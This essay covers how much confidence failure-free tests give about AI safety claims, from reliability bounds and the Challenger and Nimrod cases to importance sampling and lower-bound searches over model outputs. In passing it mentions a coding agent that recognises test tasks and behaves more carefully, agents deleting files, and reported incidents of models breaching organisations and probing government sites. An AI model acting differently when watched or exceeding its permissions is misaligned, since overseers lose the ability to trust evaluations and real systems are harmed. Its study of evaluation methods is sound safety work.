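A good record is the most obvious kind of evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. An AI company whose last four models never leaked customers' data could claim a probability of about 83% that the fifth won't either. Even this figure assumes that the fifth model resembles the others in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. It also assumes that the company knows the earlier models succeeded,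 although a rare leak may have gone unnoticed.

Mathematical proofs can rule out particular failures, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them. One view is that the improvement is still not dramatic, because a reasonable belief based on the company's record becomes the prior for the test, and the test's length limits how much confidence it can add.

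This is why the prior needs its own justification. If a developer reports 99% confidence after a short test, most of that confidence came from the prior. The clean run can make a personal opinion look like a measurement, so readers need to see what the prior was based on and how much of it would survive a sceptical review.

Sometimes it is better to lower the reliability that a system must be shown to have. When the British nuclear power station Sizewell B was being licensed in the early 1990s, its emergency shutdown software had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler, hardware-based shutdown system for which a stronger claim could be supported. Regulators accepted the weaker claim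 for the software based on its development process and an analysis of its code. Extensive realistic testing supported that claim with high confidence, but only after the reactor was licensed.

### What the bound assumes

The bound 3/n assumes ideal conditions, which real tests never quite meet. Strigini accepts that the assumption that a system and its use don't change is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful. If the evidence can't support a claim even under ideal conditions, there is no need to argue about the conditions. If the claim passes that check, each assumption needs a closer look.

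Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the inputs in testing and in use must follow identical distributions, not merely similar ones. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The maker's records contain no such inputs, because nobody thinks of maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends the combination, the software will fail each time, even though the two distributions agree on every other input.

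No chatbot developer can meet this standard, but it is possible to work out how well a test covers a particular group of users. If a share s of the test inputs comes from that group, only sn tests bear on it, and its bound is about 3/(sn). Suppose one prompt in 1,000 in a million-prompt test is in Welsh. The overall bound is 3 in a million, but the bound for Welsh speakers is 3 in 1,000. A mismatch can also make the bound too pessimistic, if the test contains more dangerous inputs than real use does. (Importance sampling does this on purpose and corrects for it afterwards. Extrapolation from near misses is another way to estimate rates below the bound.)

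The bound on the failure rate assumes that the trials are independent. A developer might produce a million prompts by writing 1,000 and having a model rephrase each one 1,000 times. If all the rephrased versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. Real correlations will usually be weaker than this, but Salako warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

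Independence also requires that one trial leaves nothing behind that could affect the next. Ladkin and Littlewood recommend checking that the software starts each run from a defined initial state. An AI assistant that keeps notes on its user between conversations doesn't start each conversation from such a state. Its thousandth conversation with someone may go wrong because of something it stored in the third, and a test that gives every conversation a blank memory would miss this failure.

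The bound on the failure rate applies only to the version tested, with the same instructions, tools and filters. If a company tests a new version on a million replies every month without a failure, the bound after a year is still 3 in a million, not 3 in 12 million. To pool the results, the company would have to argue that no update made the model worse. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to doubt that: in some large systems with a long history of repairs, a further repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

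Even if the model stays the same, its failure rate can change because people learn new ways to make it fail. A jailbreak that nobody knew during the test may be widely shared online a month later.

**A reliable grader.** Suppose the grader catches a share r of the failures and misses the rest at random. The probability that a test produces a visible failure is then rp instead of p. Setting (1 − rp)^n = 0.05 gives

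p ≈ 3/(rn)

A grader that catches half the failures doubles the bound, and one that catches a tenth multiplies it by ten.

The developer has to estimate r, and that estimate is also uncertain. If the grader catches all 20 failures that testers planted, r could still be as low as 86% at the same 95% confidence level. It could be even lower for real failures that are subtler than the planted ones.

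False alarms can lower r in tests large enough to find rare failures. If a grader wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000, a million replies produce 100 false alarms, which a few people can check carefully. Three billion replies produce 300,000, and reviewers who have dismissed thousands of false alarms may well dismiss a real failure too.

The effects of these weaknesses multiply. Suppose a test records no failures in a million replies, but the replies come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, and the grader catches only half the failures. There are then only 100,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 6 in 100,000. At a billion uses a day, the model could be failing 60,000 times a day, compared with 3,000 if the replies were independent and the grader caught every failure.

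Uncertainty about the assumptions also limits how much confidence any number of tests can justify. Suppose someone thinks a safety claim has a 10% chance of being true and the grader has a 5% chance of being unable to recognise the failure at all. A false claim then has at least a 5% chance of passing every test, so by the likelihood-ratio formula, belief in the claim can't rise above 69%. To justify more confidence than that, the developer would have to check the grader.

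### "Proven in use"

A long record of real use can be worth more than any test because it covers so many real inputs. Engineers call software "proven in use" when they accept it for a critical job based on such a record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case in which a company wants to run safety-critical software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function. Its target is less than one failure in ten million hours. Showing this at 99% confidence takes 46 million failure-free hours, so on the numbers alone the company has more than twice the evidence it needs.

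They think this approach generally doesn't work. For the numbers to apply, the company would have to show that the new use will present the same inputs in the same proportions, that someone noticed and recorded every past failure, including those concealed by another fault, and that the failure rate stayed constant. It would also have to rule out hidden dependencies. In one assessment, the developer assured the assessors that its software didn't rely on GPS signals and said it had tried to avoid this. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly, a problem that years of use with GPS available would never have revealed.

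If people have had a billion conversations with an AI model and no terrible failure is known, the same calculation gives a bound of 3 in a billion only if every failure would have come to light. Users may not recognise a failure, or may not report it. If the company hears about one failure in 1,000, then r is 0.001 and the bound is 3 in a million, which allows up to 3,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. The billion conversations may also include few attempts at a particular harm. If serious attempts to obtain a poison gas recipe are again one in ten million, there would be about 100 of them. Even if every success came to light, we could conclude only that fewer than about 3% of attempts succeed.

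The argument is strongest when the failure is easy to notice and both the system and its use stay the same. It is weakest when a company uses a chatbot's record to justify giving the same model control of a customer's computer, since the chatbot had no opportunity to cause failures such as deleting files. Even an excellent record under nearly ideal conditions describes only the past. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

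## How people and organisations come to trust untested claims

Few people calculate how much confidence a failure-free record supports before they decide to trust a system, although the calculation is easy. They are more likely to rely on their own experience, on how things went last time, or on a document arguing that the system is safe. Any of these can create more confidence than the tests justify, even if everyone involved is honest. Misplaced confidence can also build up across a whole field, because false claims that are hard to refute keep circulating.

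### Learning from experience

People tend to give a rare event too much weight in their choices when they read its probability, and too little when they learn about it only from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two experimentally in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004).

A hundred students at the Technion in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half of them read a description of each gamble, with its payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press showed one random outcome of the gamble behind that button, and the students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money. Three of the six pairs gave these results:

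| Choice | Students who read the odds | Students who pressed the buttons |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of losing 32 points over a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| An 80% chance of winning 4 points over a certain 3 | 36% | 88% |
| A 2.5% chance of winning 32 points over a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The first row is the closest to a safety decision, because the gamble usually costs nothing but occasionally costs a lot. Twice as many students accepted it when they had learned about it by trying it out. Across all six pairs, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience makes people give too little weight to rare events.

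The students who pressed the buttons stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. On average across the pairs, 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. This affected their choices. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 points less often than expected chose that gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

Small samples produce this pattern even if people reason perfectly about what they see. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which an event has a 10% chance. On average, the event will occur twice per person. About 392 people will see it once or never, and 323 will see it more than twice, so underestimates outnumber overestimates. Hertwig and colleagues also found that people seemed to give later draws more weight. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75%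 of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to appear in the last few draws, so this habit would make people underweight it even after a long search.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that small samples explain almost all of the effect. When they reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had actually seen, most choices fitted prospect theory, the standard account of how people overweight rare events described to them. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them afterwards to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched the frequencies the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. On this view, many students neglected rare events because they had never seen one, not because they were especially prone to overlook them.

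Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting of rare events goes beyond sampling error. The largest body of evidence is Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, which covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap between description and experience was 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than in the original experiment. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and almost disappeared when both options were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, and in 36% of trials people missed at least one possible outcome. But a gap remained in five of six problems even in trials where the observed frequencies closely matched the true probabilities.

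At the failure rates that matter in AI safety, small samples alone would be enough to make people discount a failure, because hardly any user would ever see one. The experiments used much more common events, with probabilities of 2.5% to 20%, and stakes of less than a dollar, so we can't infer from them how strongly a developer would discount a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

The remedy depends on why people misjudge rare failures. If the only reason is that they see too few cases, a shared record of every user's failures should correct them. If they also discount what they have seen, or rely too much on their most recent experience, the record may not be enough. Warnings can also wear off. When people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they tend to accept the certain loss at first, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they prefer the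 gamble. Similarly, a programmer who reads that a coding agent occasionally deletes files may start making backups but stop within a week.

### Near misses

People can stay confident even after seeing signs of trouble, and small samples don't explain why. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in failure but didn't, partly by luck. It is evidence of the danger, but people can also count it as another success.

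Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

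In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on how often a failure occurred, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt that the risk was lower, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of its probability. This counts against the most charitable explanation, that they had treated the near misses as evidence and revised the failure rate. An organisation could therefore keep the correct figure in its risk register while its staff behave as if it were lower.

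Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared with both hurricanes and oil drilling. The wording of an incident report may therefore matter a good deal. Suppose a coding agent starts to delete a customer's database and a dropped connection stops it. "No data lost" and "only a network fault prevented the loss of all data" are both accurate, but a team that logs the first will probably count the task as free of incidents.

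The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from one of its solid-fuel booster rockets through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. On earlier flights, gas had eroded some of these rings or blown past them, and each time the shuttle had returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, objected in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that officials took the success of those flights as evidence of safety, even though the designers had never expected the rings to erode.

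NASA officials treated damage to a space shuttle's O-ring seal as evidence of a safety margin. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when the cut was three times as deep. They concluded that the seal had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but the beam was not supposed to crack at all, and nobody knows how far the next crack will go.

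Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. For comparison, a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that careful work might bring it below 1 in 100.

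But the estimates didn't depend only on whether someone was a manager or an engineer. NASA's managers again put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, and the engineers who reported to them put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

Challenger's final flight was the space shuttle programme's 25th. Engineers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 successes before that flight was 79% under the engineers' figure and almost 100% under the managers'. The likelihood ratio between the two is only about 1.3, so the run of successes was almost no help in choosing between them. The seals damaged on earlier flights were much better evidence, but officials explained them away. By the end of the programme in 2011,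 NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman also describes how NASA loosened its standard for success. NASA seems to have started with the US Federal Aviation Administration's practice, under which engineers could certify an engine for a given time only after two sample engines had run twice that long without failing. A crack in a turbine blade counted as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's engines, NASA first limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, which was when inspectors had found the earliest cracks. This limit left no margin, where the original rule had required a factor of two. Later NASA counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman remarked. The change might have been defensible, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but it removed the failures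 from the record without any change to the engines.

Feynman suspected NASA's management of exaggerating the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for its own benefit or for outsiders'. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures, examining each case of erosion and finding technical reasons to accept it, rather than managers knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule. The damage they had accepted, she writes, became the baseline for the next flight, so slightly worse damage no longer looked alarming. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

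The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers exaggerate, an organisation can publish the engineers' risk estimates next to the managers'. If the engineers have gradually accepted the danger too, their estimates will also be too low, and the organisation would do better to write down in advance which warning signs will stop the next flight. Similarly, a developer could decide before testing an AI agent that any attempt to delete files outside the project counts as a failure, even if a permission check blocks it.

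### Arguments written to confirm a conclusion

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force lost the Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, over Afghanistan after it had refuelled in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had been completed about 18 months earlier. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

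Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that a careful one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. In his view, the people who produced the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the task as paperwork. According to the executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the contractor, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified".

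The 30-year record thus weakened the safety case without needing to be cited as evidence, because it had already persuaded its writers that there was little to find. A search by people who expect to find nothing is a weak test, because if they miss a danger, the finished document will still seem to confirm what they believed at the start.

The inquiry found similar faults in a significant proportion of the Ministry of Defence's other safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces its list of faults, which includes excessive length, safety cases written to give the desired answer, and self-fulfilling prophecies. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind authors that their job is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the UK Military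 Aviation Authority's 2014 presentation *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave*.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies system safety, argues that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Engineers who set out to show that the system is unsafe would look in different places. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) consider confirmation bias a credible worry, though they reject some other criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that engineers only write them at the end of development. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for the wider problem of safety work that reassures people without giving them good grounds for it.

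Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Wilkinson defends them in *Review of Leveson Paper*, replying to Leveson that the requirement followed a careful public inquiry, which concluded that prescriptive rules alone would not have been enough. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) takes the Nimrod findings as support for safety cases, provided people use them properly, because Haddon-Cave thought a competent one would have saved the aircraft.

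This is hard to settle by studying accidents. Official inquiries begin after disasters, so they rarely examine a complacent organisation that was lucky or a safety case that prevented an accident. Challenger and Nimrod show in detail how misplaced trust can form, but they can't show how often it does, or whether Britain would have had fewer accidents without safety cases. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

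One reply to Leveson keeps the safety case and builds the search for errors into it. A defeater is a reason why an argument might fail even if its evidence is correct. The authors record each defeater they or their reviewers can think of, and then either answer it with evidence, weaken the claim, or leave the defeater visible as an open doubt. Take the earlier claim that a coding agent deletes files outside its project in fewer than one task in 10,000, with 50,000 test tasks as evidence. A reviewer might record these defeaters:

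- The grader compares lists of file names, so it misses a file that the agent has emptied or overwritten.
- Customers grant wider permissions than the test accounts had.
- The agent recognises the test tasks and takes more care with them.

The developer can answer the first question by comparing the files' contents and rerunning the test. It can answer the second by testing with wider permissions, or by restricting the claim to customers who don't grant them. The third is much harder and may have to go unanswered, in which case the developer should say so in the claim.

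Researchers have started to apply this method to AI. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues work through an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. They use Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases in which searching for defeaters is central. They find it difficult to quantify how much confidence such an argument deserves, but think that trying to do so could improve the argument, and they suggest how developers could decide which defeaters to investigate first. Some obvious candidates come from work done in 2026. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that behaviour on common inputs may carry little information about rare ones, which is a defeater for any safety case that relies on ordinary prompts. Another is the mismatch that made OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking about 21 times too low.

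Listing defeaters can still become a formality. The Nimrod's safety case listed hazards but left many of them open. Finding no further defeaters may also mean little when the people searching wrote the argument and want to release the product. The same result would be more convincing from outside reviewers who had access to the evidence and something to gain from finding a flaw.

### Slow refutation keeps false claims alive

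Even if nobody reasoned badly, false claims would build up in any field where they are hard to refute. Imagine two fields in which half of all new claims are false. In one, a false claim has a 90% chance of exposure each year, and in the other it has a 1% chance. True claims always survive. If f is the share of claims that are false at the start and d is the yearly chance of exposure, the share of surviving claims that are false after t years is

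f(1 − d)^t / [f(1 − d)^t + (1 − f)]

| | 90% chance of exposure a year | 1% chance of exposure a year |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that survive five years | 0.001% | 95% |
| Surviving claims that are false after five years | 0.001% | 49% |
| Time until only 1% of surviving claims are false | 2 years | about 457 years |

Five years without a refutation is an excellent reason to believe a claim in the first field but almost no reason to believe one in the second, even though the claims in both are equally old and equally unrefuted. Someone who learned to trust old claims in the first field would be wrong about half the time in the second.

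AI companies make both easy-to-test and hard-to-test claims about the same product. If a company says that its model can translate business letters into Polish, thousands of Polish speakers can check this on the day of release. If it says that the model will never help anyone make a nerve agent, a counterexample may take years to appear. A good record on translation shows that the company is honest and competent about things its customers can check, but it is not a record on claims like the one about nerve agents.

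A person who makes a false claim in the slow field has a 5% chance of being caught within five years. If being caught is the only penalty, careless people do about as well there as careful ones, and the share of new claims that are false may rise above one half.

In real fields, unlike in this example, people sometimes "refute" true claims by mistake, and the chance of exposure changes as more people use a system or as testers get better tools. If better testing raised the yearly chance of exposure in the slow field from 1% to 30%, the share of false claims among the five-year survivors would fall from 49% to 14%.

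The chance that a false claim is exposed depends on people noticing failures and reporting them, which can take months even at companies that keep detailed logs. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An outsider who claimed in May or June that no Anthropic model had ever done such a thing in a test would apparently have been wrong, but there was no public counterexample at the time.

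*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents probed US government websites during the summer and that the company disclosed this in September. Sometimes the victim notices first. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

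These dates show that failures can happen for weeks or months without appearing in the public record. They are much weaker evidence that people became more confident during that time. Some employees may have had doubts all along, and a company may have already known about a failure and been investigating it for part of the time before disclosure. To show that the absence of reported failures made anyone more confident, researchers would need to have asked people for their estimates before the failures became known. The experiments on rare events and near misses make this effect plausible, but they involved small gambles and imaginary projects, not AI developers judging their own models. Any delay calculated from known incidents is also probably too short, because it leaves out the failures that nobody has found yet.

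## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

A developer who tests a million replies without seeing a failure can only conclude that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. Two other methods aim to estimate much lower rates from a few hundred or a few thousand samples by using more information than whether each reply failed.

One method deliberately causes a model to fail, counts the failures, and adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for having caused them. It suits failures that appear in only a small fraction of the model's replies to a known input, such as a misplaced decimal point. Another method measures how close the model comes to failing on each test input, then extrapolates to riskier inputs that were not in the test.

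### Elicitation probability

Both methods rely on the elicitation probability (the chance that a fixed prompt produces the unwanted behaviour). The obvious way to estimate it is to sample many replies to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, none of which used a jailbreak. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They first recorded each model's "greedy" reply, produced by always choosing the most probable next token. Then they sampled 10,000 replies to each request with the usual randomness, and a grader model marked each one as harmful or harmless.

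| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful replies to more requests.

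With this many replies, even a very accurate grader could make a harmless model look harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests would appear to have drawn a harmful reply from a model that never gave one. The grader's error rate was probably lower than that, because it flagged no replies to 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. An error rate of one in 50,000 would explain the other 18%. If the grader made mistakes equally often on every model, they would account for less than half of the 74% of requests with flagged replies from Llama-3.1-8B.

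### Making rare outputs common

Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute and reveals little about rates below one in 10,000. Importance sampling needs fewer samples. The tester builds an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful replies often, then samples from that version. The more the unsafe version raises the probability of a harmful reply, the less weight the tester gives that reply in the estimate.

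For a fixed prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives reply x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader calls the reply harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The tester samples k replies x₁, …, x_k from the unsafe version and calculates

estimated elicitation probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the real model, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. This weighting corrects for the higher rate on average, because the sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over all replies equals the sum of p(x) × h(x), which is the elicitation probability. The method suits language models well because they assign a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying those probabilities along a reply gives p(x) and q(x) exactly.

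Suppose a model can give only three replies to a prompt:

| Reply | Real model, p | Unsafe version, q | Weight, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | not needed, since h = 0 |
| Harmful reply A | 0.008% | 30% | 1/3,750 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.002% | 20% | 1/10,000 |

The true elicitation probability is 0.01%, or one in 10,000, so a tester who samples 100 replies from the real model has a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one. If the tester instead samples 100 replies from the unsafe version and gets A 27 times, B 24 times and 49 refusals, the estimate is (27/3,750 + 24/10,000)/100 = 0.0096%, very close to the true rate. The typical error with 100 samples from the unsafe version is about 12% of the true rate. Sampling from the real model would take about 750,000 replies to match that accuracy.

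Real unsafe versions of a model fit much less well, and Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, not thousands of times fewer. They made their unsafe versions by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. To find a direction in that activity associated with refusing, they used the difference between its average over 128 harmful requests and its average over 128 harmless ones. Partly removing this direction makes the model refuse less often.

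Removing too much of it makes the estimate unreliable. The unsafe version then gives many harmful replies that the real model would hardly ever write, and a few samples with large weights dominate the result. To keep the two models close, the researchers could blend their word choices, or let the unsafe version start a reply and the real model finish it. An automatic search chose the settings for each model, using a tenth of the requests.

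Estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. The researchers report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, a rate at which 500 ordinary replies would have only a 5% chance of containing a failure. They also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B flatter users or make up facts, using 20 leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

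This comparison does not cover the very low failure rates for which the method would be most useful. The researchers had to leave out every request for which 10,000 brute-force samples contained no harmful reply (82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B), because a count of zero gives nothing to compare with. They therefore checked the method only down to rates of about one in 10,000. They also publish far lower estimates, including one of five in a trillion for Phi-4, which nobody could check by sampling.

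Importance sampling can fail badly if the unsafe version rarely produces one of the real model's failures. Suppose the real model in the example also gives a third harmful reply, C, once in 1,000 replies, but steering reduces C's rate to once in 10,000 in the unsafe version. A tester who samples 1,000 replies from the unsafe version has a 90% chance of not seeing C, in which case the estimate will be about one in 10,000, when the true rate is 11 times higher. In the other 10% of cases, C appears and its weight of 10 raises the estimate to at least 1%. Sampling 1,000 replies from the real model would have revealed C 63% of the time. The importance sampling estimate is right on average, but most testers would get a figure that is far too low and see no sign of the error in their samples.

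Large overestimates are less of a worry than large underestimates. The estimate can't be negative and its average equals the true rate, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of runs. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true rate with 95% confidence. There is no such general limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true rate.

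The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders who can only send prompts cannot use it. It deliberately causes many failures, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. The risk is small when the output is text on a researcher's screen, but an unsafe version of an agent that can run commands would need careful isolation.

### Lower bounds that are certain

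In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) get a lower bound that doesn't depend on luck in sampling by searching for harmful replies and adding up their probabilities. The probabilities of different replies can be added because a model gives only one reply at a time. If a search finds three harmful replies with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million, the elicitation probability is at least 3.5 in a million, since any harmful replies the search missed can only raise it.

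The search treats all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. At each step it extends the most promising partial reply, judged by its probability and by how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity during known harmful replies. Once a partial reply is harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful too, so the search adds the probability of the whole branch to its total and moves on. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. This bound is valid without proof that the search method is good, because missing harmful branches only makes it lower.

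In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of a bomb. After generating only 1,000 tokens, the search established that the elicitation probability at one setting was at least 6 in 10 million. For Phi-4, which received a similar question with an innocent pretext, the highest lower bound was 3 in 100 trillion. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced only about a dozen replies from Phi-4, none harmful, which left a 95% interval from zero to 28%. The search can also expose unusual triggers. In one case, an improbable first token, "IAA", led to harmful replies whenever it occurred.

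A lower bound can refute a safety claim. If a developer claims that Llama answers the bomb question harmfully at most once in ten million replies, a lower bound of 6 in ten million shows that the claim is false, however many tests the model passes. The bound for Phi-4 refutes little more than the claim that it never happens. If the true rate were 3 in 100 trillion, a model asked that question 2.5 billion times a day, the number of messages ChatGPT received daily in 2025, would fail about once every 36 years on average.

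However, the true rate could be much higher, so a lower bound can't establish that a model is safe. A low bound may mean that harmful replies are extremely rare or that the search missed the common ones, and a search that finds nothing gives a bound of zero for any model. In principle, the researchers could also get a guaranteed upper bound by adding up the probabilities of harmless replies and subtracting the total from 1. But a model can phrase a harmless reply in so many ways that any practical search would cover very little of their total probability.

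The guarantee depends on how accurately the grader identifies harmful replies. In three of the experiments, the grader was a list of forbidden words, such as the names of three chemicals. A refusal that mentioned one of them would have counted as harmful, so the bound applies to the probability of those words, not the probability of dangerous advice. Each bound also covers only a single prompt at a single setting of the model's randomness, with replies of up to 128 tokens. At the lowest randomness setting tested, the bound for Phi-4 was zero.

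### From one prompt to many

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for a reworded version. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. They estimated that Phi-4 had a five in a trillion chance of giving a harmful reply when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but a 1.5 in 1,000 chance, 300 million times higher, when asked for "ways to belittle someone based on their gender".

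Nobody can check the lower of those estimates, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. The researchers took 100 of the requests and sampled 100 replies to each from Llama-3.1-8B. The original wording drew at least one harmful reply for 11% of the requests, compared with 61% for the riskiest rewrite.

A developer therefore needs to know how elicitation probabilities vary across the prompts that users might send, especially how high the highest ones are. If the developer has estimates for a sample of prompts, and F(τ) is the share of them at or below a threshold τ, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. Angell and colleagues used this method on 30% of the rewrites to predict the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. That was a fairly easy test, since the new set was only about twice as large and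 apparently consisted mostly of rewrites of the same requests. If no prompt in the sample exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero for any number of new prompts.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

To predict prompts riskier than any in the test, a developer has to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of m test inputs.
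2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share of all inputs that would score higher as i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where S is the share from the previous step.
5. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n. This is roughly where the riskiest of n inputs should lie.

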